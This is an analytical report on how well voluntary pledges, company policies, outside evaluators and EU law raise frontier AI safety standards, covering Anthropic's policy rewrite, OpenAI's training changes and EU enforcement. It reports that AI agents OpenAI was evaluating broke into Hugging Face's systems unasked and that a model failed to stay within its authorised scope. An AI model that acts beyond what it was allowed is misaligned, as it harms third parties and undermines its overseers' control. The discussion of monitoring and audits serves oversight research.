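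Most Chinese developers have made their promises at home. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025. Their promise to assess the safety of their models before release added little, because Chinese rules had required security assessments for many public AI services since August 2023. The promise to keep testing a model throughout its life, including for alignment, may have added more. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but Zhang and colleagues note that it did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot judge how it responded to what it found.

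### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic is the clearest case for judging whether a safety standard holds when companies compete. It was the first company to publish a safety framework, in September 2023, and in February 2026 it rewrote the framework's central promise because it did not expect its rivals to match it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place or stop. The third set, ASL-3, was meant for models that could help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic put it into effect in May 2025.

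The commitment had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, though many people did not read them that way.

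Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the steps the company will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous |
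| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments | Make the same case for well-funded attackers, probably with security that could stop a state from stealing the model |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Start ambitious security projects, log and monitor its own AI development, publish reports with outside review | Make the case even for leading states and for company insiders, and show that the model itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

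Anthropic says it cannot commit to the last column on its own. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

The new version also introduced two kinds of document. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report that estimates the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only in-house, and explains why it decided to go ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding.

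An appendix describes how Anthropic will respond to its competitors in three cases. Two of them concern models that Anthropic calls highly capable, which are in the last row of the table.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their safety or do better, and delay if it has to.
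- If one competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The second case works like an entry clause, since the duty binds Anthropic only when its rivals are careful too. But this condition is much harder to meet than the Montreal Protocol's, because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the duty, whereas the Protocol took effect once countries with two-thirds of consumption had joined. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. If an agreement gave every developer reliable evidence about its rivals' safety work, the clause could begin to bind without a change in wording.

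Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
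| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Rewrites the threshold for automated research, and guarantees the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with regular clearance |

The April changes strengthened outside review. The July change to the research threshold is harder to classify. Under the new wording, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall pace stayed constant. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. The new wording also allows the company to become heavily dependent on AI to do its research without triggering the strictest measures.

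None of the four revisions restored the commitment to pause. The point added in version 3.1 comes closest. Under its wording in version 3.4, the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover.

### The defence and the criticism

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, thinks the old commitment would have done harm. He argues that rivals close behind would have treated a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity and kept going. He also doesn't think a pause would have warned others effectively, because the evidence of danger is rarely clear enough. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company that stopped work in that position would look alarmist.

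Karnofsky also describes the old rules' effects inside Anthropic. ASL-3 was difficult but achievable, and it pushed many departments to work together on filters that block dangerous requests. The next levels seemed to require security against state-backed thieves within about two years. He thinks Anthropic could not have achieved this without pausing, perhaps for years, so staff had a reason to argue that a model was still below the threshold for those levels. Karnofsky says he never wanted such policies to make single companies pause, and he regrets that the original policy gave so strong an impression that they would.

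Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly and offered more transparency instead. They prefer the last option, and note that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment but not the reports. They would also have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for the safety goals. As things stand, Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

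Harsher critics say that if a company can rewrite a promise once it becomes inconvenient, it never made one. Some recall Anthropic employees telling them that the policy bound the company, and say that people chose jobs partly on that basis. These critics also reject the idea that a careful developer must keep up with careless ones, because in their view a developer that matches its least careful rival's speed is no longer careful.

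The protections on Anthropic's existing models did not change between January and March 2026, so an assessor who compared only those would find that the standard had held. But the rule for more dangerous future models became weaker. If Karnofsky is right that no frontier developer would pause for long because of a policy like this, the old rule would have had little effect on the decision to pause, and dropping it mainly hurt the company's credibility. If he is wrong, Anthropic gave up the most demanding promise that any of these companies had made. He has an interest in the answer, and nothing has happened yet that would show whether he is right.

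The claim that a company could make the world less safe by pausing alone is not obviously true. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe still fell when one of three labs held back, though only about a quarter as much as it would under a rule for all three. But the labs in the model are identical, while Anthropic assumes that it is more careful than its competitors and that the world would lose something if it fell behind.

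By Anthropic's account, the old policy raised its standard for a time. Anthropic (2026) says it built better filters to comply with ASL-3 and could do so alone at reasonable cost. It then changed the policy before the more expensive levels came into force. Downs and his colleagues would have predicted this, since they expect unenforced promises to hold only while they are easy to keep.

In the Seoul promise, Anthropic told governments that it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below its threshold. Anthropic's policy now guarantees a delay only when it is well ahead of its rivals or when every relevant rival is careful too. The Seoul promise did not prevent this change. The other signatories could argue that they are entitled to the same exception, and the Seoul text gives governments no way to punish any of them.

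### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

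The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks whether these controls work, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

How much this adds depends on what each company already did. Anthropic is the easiest to check because its policy is so detailed.

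| Layer | What Anthropic's policy already included | What the accord could add |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and monitoring for misaligned AI | An explicit duty on cybersecurity, which the policy does not treat as a category of its own |
| Internal team | An officer in charge of the policy, and regular internal reviews | Very little |
| Outside auditor | A yearly check on whether the company followed its procedures, and outside review of Risk Reports in some cases | A regular check on whether the controls actually work |
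| Board committee | Oversight by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | One committee responsible for getting problems fixed |

The outside auditor is the most promising of the four steps, even for Anthropic, whose yearly review covers procedures but not results. It could add considerably more at a company with no regular outside review. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would comply.

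None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. The Seoul promise did, although each company chose its own. The accord calls for more checking than the Seoul promise but leaves companies freer to decide what to do with the results. This is also why the accord does nothing to slow the race in Gan's model.

Wang and colleagues drew on the 2023 promises to recommend that commitments be aimed at the right companies, precise, and open to public verification. The accord does better than those promises on targeting and partly better on precision. Most of its six signatories train frontier models, whereas the 2023 list included many companies that did not. Its layers are more precise than a general promise to advance safety research, but it does not define what counts as a working control. It does no better on public verification, because the auditors report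 to the company's own board and have no stated duty to publish anything.

Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and that the accord allows for governments to write the measures into law later. The meetings could raise standards if the most careful company persuades the others to adopt its practices. The companies could also settle on whatever the least willing of the six will accept, and a law based on that standard would then lock it in.

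The follow-up so far has mostly been dates and plans. An executive order from the same day gave officials 60 days to propose a legal definition of superintelligence. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work. It is too early to judge compliance, because the first deadline iDNES.cz reported is the end of 2026. An assessor who wants to measure more than compliance should record now which of the six companies already used outside auditors in September and how much those auditors could see.

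The audits might also affect Anthropic in a way the accord does not mention. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a convincing case for its own safety. Good audits of the other signatories could provide part of that evidence, but Anthropic would have to see the findings, and it would still know little about developers that did not sign, including those in China.

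## Judging pressure from incidents, outside evaluators and staff

Outsiders other than governments can also press a developer to be more careful. In the second half of 2026, the victim of an attack, non-profit evaluators, researchers and rival executives all put pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies changed how they train their models, though no treaty required it. As with an agreement, the hard part of judging the effect of this pressure is estimating what the companies would have done anyway, in this case out of alarm or fear of lawsuits.

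### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to.

Until then, OpenAI's published rules mainly covered models it released. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fitted new rules in California and the EU. The framework applied to models in external use, and only in some cases to models in internal use. It may understate what OpenAI did, because the company's older Preparedness Framework included internal practices that went further than the law.

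In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company announced a wider pause in September. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* was describing how the company would resume frontier training with stronger defences.

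The pauses were temporary, but OpenAI also changed its regular procedures. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from training to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use where a model has tools. The company still makes these decisions itself, though an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review them.

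OpenAI also called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to develop or use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed them almost two years earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants. Its guidelines include manual checks of training data, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and alerts that automatically pause a run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not the later use of a model inside or outside the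 company.

Hugging Face probably had the clearest outside influence. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. If Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in or had kept quiet, OpenAI might have found out later and could have dealt with it privately.

The pauses look more like a result of the company's own alarm. A developer whose agents escape from a test has an obvious reason to find out why before training further. OpenAI announced the August pause about a week before METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its investigation of the attack. OpenAI traced the September pause to a failure in one of its own training runs, although the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents involving US government websites.

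Legal exposure could explain the shelved release, since a developer may have to pay for the damage when an agent exceeds its instructions. Customers will also hesitate to buy such an agent. OpenAI is also one of five developers facing a lawsuit aimed at stopping their work on AI, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Even so, the shelved release is good evidence that OpenAI held itself to some standard, because withholding a finished product costs money. It is weaker evidence that the standard had risen, since nobody knows whether OpenAI would have released the same model a year earlier.

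The new rules for training and internal use are a clearer improvement, because they cover stages that the May framework mostly left out. The attack itself probably caused most of that improvement, and the publicity made it harder for OpenAI to do less.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Before September 2026, outside evaluators mostly saw what a developer chose to show them. The UK AI Security Institute could not order a delay, so its findings could change a release only if the developer acted on them. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the previous year.

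On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept to its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same.

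Evaluators then tried to influence the terms. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories said that evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations and let them disagree in public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions.

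NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. On 14 October METR publicly proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its terms a day later, and OpenAI followed on 16 November.

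| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and conversations with researchers |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Only what it needs to assess four claims about whether models work against their developer |
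| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that METR does not normally get access to model architecture because its staff may also work with Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic may share it when the need is great enough. The METR team cannot discuss what it sees with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

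Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At OpenAI, METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make their systems safer. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire, so this work is closer to consulting than to an independent audit.

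Anthropic has largely carried out its pledge with one organisation, and OpenAI has carried out part of its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four partners OpenAI chose but argues that limited projects are not the employee-like access Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of meeting the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord calls for outside auditors, so it is another possible explanation for what OpenAI did in November. It can't explain Anthropic's pledge, which came more than two weeks before the accord was signed.

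METR probably had some influence over the terms at Anthropic, because a company gains little credibility from an evaluator that the public doesn't trust or that withdraws. But the companies still choose their evaluators, and in November Kumari observed in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing remained in-house.

With this access, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from released models. Amodei had already written in September that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, so he may have learned little from the estimate, but it gave governments and competitors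 better grounds to believe him. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's internal progress.

### The call to slow down and the replies

Researchers and staff had also been pressing for a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in July 2026 more than 1,300 computer scientists used the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* to ask Washington to support international work on tools for controlling how fast frontier AI advances. Because the signatories were asking a government for tools, a company could agree with them without changing anything. In September, shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the danger of AI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says he thinks the resignation brought safety concerns into the mainstream and helped the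 essay get a good reception.

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that more capable agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. He acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, and argued that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had been its own.

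He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Researchers can now study these faults in current models. He now believes even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. This argument depends on developers using the time for safety research, and on later models having similar faults.

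Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

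Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. But Musk's initial reply was only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* treated neither his statement nor Altman's as a full endorsement of the plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but not from a model that escapes while its developer is training or testing it.

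Others rejected the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed that the whole industry needed to slow down. Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mostly protect the leading companies and their profits. Some politicians thought Amodei wanted too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

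On 30 November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, which could weaken its competitive position. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* relays Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company led by three months, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. Anthropic may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

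Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and said the wait could get longer (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). The effect depends on how soon the company previously started using new models this way. If its checks already took ten days, for example, the rule adds four days.

Amodei said that no specific incident had caused the delay. There are several other possible explanations:

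- Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, and a reputation for safety may appeal to investors and customers. Its share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.
- Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and a company that expects regulation has a reason to adopt rules that it would like to see in the law.
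- Amodei was moving in this direction before the attack. In Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, he had already complained that politics was too slow for AI, and he wanted governments to be able to intervene when a dangerous model was about to go into use.
- Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November, so a later start on the next one may have been easier to afford.

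In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, but he gives no example that an outsider could check. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a company that stays at the frontier to influence others' safety practices makes them race faster as well.

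### Conditions under which outsiders seem to matter

| | Harm traced to one developer | Evaluators with inside access | Rivals under similar pressure | Government able to impose costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training rules | Yes | Partly, after the attack | Partly | Through the courts and state law | Broader checks |
| Embedded evaluators | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | No, only a voluntary accord | Much more access at Anthropic, some at OpenAI |
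| Anthropic's delay | No | Yes | No | Perhaps, through a future law | At least six weeks |
| Joint slowdown | No | Not across the industry | No | The US president refused | None by early December |

These four cases are very little evidence. Four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, and the cases can cover at most four of them. The cases also involve the same two companies in the same five months, and the attack on Hugging Face influenced all of them. Meta and xAI would make a useful comparison, but they disclose less about how they work. The conditions are therefore guesses about what to look for in future cases.

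Harm that can be traced to one developer seems to matter because the developer can't make the usual excuses. OpenAI couldn't attribute the attack to the industry in general, and it had to explain what it would do differently. A warning about AI as a whole lets every company think that another one is the problem. Yet Anthropic delayed its model without such an incident, so traceable harm isn't necessary for every change.

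Access for evaluators makes it harder for a company to overstate what it does. But it may not change the company's decisions, because an evaluator such as METR can publish an alarming finding but cannot stop a training run. Mowshowitz has the same worry about Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk reports and audits. He thinks a company could evade them by writing a report that satisfied the rules and revealed little. Outsiders would then need someone with the power to reject the report.

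A company can go along with pressure more easily when its rivals face it too. Altman could match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators without falling behind, since both companies would bear the same burden. A company that slows down is at a much greater disadvantage if others keep going. Musk supported Amodei but doubted that research would slow. His doubt fits the assurance game, in which a developer will be careful only if it expects the others to be.

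A government could change that expectation by making every developer wait, but Trump's refusal left Anthropic to decide how long a delay to accept on its own. It chose to wait 14 days before using new models to build better ones. Amodei suggested that the law could require 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long.

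## Judging laws that reach foreign developers

A government that can't get other governments or companies to agree can still set conditions for selling in its own market. The EU has gone furthest with this in AI. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models that apply to developers based elsewhere.

### How a rule spreads beyond its market

The political scientist David Vogel described the mechanism in 1995, using car emissions as an example. California set stricter limits than the rest of the US, so manufacturers that wanted to sell there had to build cleaner cars. Those that had already paid for cleaner engines then had a reason to support the same limits elsewhere, because their rivals would have to pay too. Vogel argued that this requires a large, rich market whose government wants strict rules, and producers who can't afford to lose that market.

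The legal scholar Anu Bradford later called the European version the Brussels effect and gave five conditions for it. The market must be large, and its regulators must be able to enforce rules and willing to make strict ones. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving, which is usually true if their customers don't move. Following different rules in different places must also cost a company more than following the strictest rule everywhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies change products sold outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. The paper predicts both effects for parts of the EU's AI rules.

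The last condition is the most doubtful for AI. In an example with invented figures, suppose a developer earns a profit of 20 in the EU and compares the costs of three responses to a rule.

| What the rule requires | Cost of following it everywhere | Cost of following it only in the EU | Cost of leaving the EU | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | 6 | 9 | 20 | Follow it everywhere |
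| Blocking one feature | 6 | 2 | 20 | Block it only in the EU |
| Waiting two months before release | 40 | 8 | 20 | Release late only in the EU |
| Redesigning the model | 60 | 25 | 20 | Leave the EU |

Tests spread easily to other markets because a developer that has tested a model for Europe has also tested it for everyone else. A delay doesn't, since the developer can launch in the US on time and make only Europeans wait. When developers are racing each other, the rules that slow them down are therefore the ones they have most reason to follow only where required.

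Developers already treat Europe separately in this way. tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om* reports a GovAI study of 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld at least 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the US. Anthropic launched the web version of Claude 3 Opus 71 days late in the EU, and Meta delayed or withheld 26 per cent of its releases there.

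Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases of delay or withholding, mostly because of data protection law. The AI Act is too recent to have had much effect on these figures. Britain's data protection law is similar to the EU's, and the researchers attribute the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to AI. Part of the delay may therefore come from uncertainty, which clearer rules could reduce without being weaker.

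### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep them secure. These requirements normally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission's AI Office can add a smaller model or exempt a larger one. A voluntary Code of Practice explains in more detail how to meet these broad duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signing brings a presumption of conformity, so regulators will treat a company that follows the code as complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance another way.

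Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company has to:

- write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office
- address at least four risks, namely weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation
- send the office a report before it puts a model on the EU market, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable
- go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable by criteria that it set beforehand
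- bring in outside evaluators for most new frontier models, with at least 20 working days of access recommended
- protect the model against theft by criminals and insiders
- report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The fourth duty goes further than anything in the White House accord, but the company chooses its own criteria, as it did under the Seoul promise.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All of these companies must still obey the AI Act if they sell powerful models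 in the EU.

### How much of the code was new

Much of the code describes what leading companies were already doing. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, equates the code's frameworks with companies' existing safety policies and its model reports with the system cards that many already publish. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers that found "a great deal of alignment" between company policies and the code's safety chapter. That general judgment doesn't establish how many measures were new or whether every company had all of them, and a practice that only one company follows would still be new for the rest.

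Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give a better idea of how much room there was for improvement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Framework | Score |
|---|---|
| Lowest (Cohere) | 8% |
| Median | 18% |
| Highest (Anthropic) | 34% |
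| Hypothetical framework with the best commitment found at any company on each criterion | 54% |

No company is best at everything, so even Anthropic would improve its score considerably by copying others. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) could push companies to do this, because it will often require signatories to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk. If one company develops a better test, the others may have to use it too, without anyone rewriting the code. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the parties had to make a decision each time they tightened a limit.

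This clause works less well if every company becomes less careful at once, because regulators and companies could then argue about what the state of the art is. Stelling and colleagues warn that several frameworks already measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Their scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring criteria do not come from the code, so the gap between 18 and 54 per cent does not measure what the code added.

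Outside evaluation is the strongest candidate for a new duty. CSIS reports that it caused heated debate during the drafting, with industry objecting that it went beyond the Act. In the earlier example of weeks of outside testing, competition would have left companies A, B and C with four, two and zero weeks. A requirement of 20 working days, or four weeks, would add two weeks at B and four at C, bringing both up to A's level but not raising the standard beyond it. The real duty is weaker, because the 20 days are only a recommendation and a company can skip outside evaluators if a model is similar to one already considered safe or if it can't find qualified experts.

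The EU's influence is also hard to separate from everyone else's. CSIS doubts that the similarity between European and American rules comes from a Brussels effect. The researcher Yoshua Bengio supported an early Californian bill and then chaired the group that drafted the code's measures for reducing technical risks. The same few companies commented on nearly every text, and compute thresholds became prominent through a 2023 American executive order. Companies, legislators and researchers were borrowing from one another, so the code may have turned an existing trend into law.

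For the most careful signatories, the code probably does more to hold their standards in place than to raise them. That can still be useful, because a company that signed the code can't simply drop its framework when a rival speeds up, as it could under the Seoul promise.

### What the Commission has been able to enforce

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise breaches until 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the office can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

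The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to be ready.

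In an October interview, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The White House accord has no Chinese signatories, but the EU can question a Chinese developer without Beijing's agreement, as long as the developer wants European customers.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter that month urging EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, through evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Its signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and wanted the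 EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Bradford's condition that regulators be able to enforce their rules is therefore only partly met.

The rules may have had one small effect before the new powers began. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' break-ins before disclosing the break-ins publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The code's duty to report incidents is a likely reason, though a company expecting trouble with a regulator might have called anyway. The safety duties did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened almost a year after they took effect.

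*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports on draft rules that would give the office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would help the office finish difficult cases, but a developer that expects the race to be decided within two years has little reason to fear a fine that could come years later.

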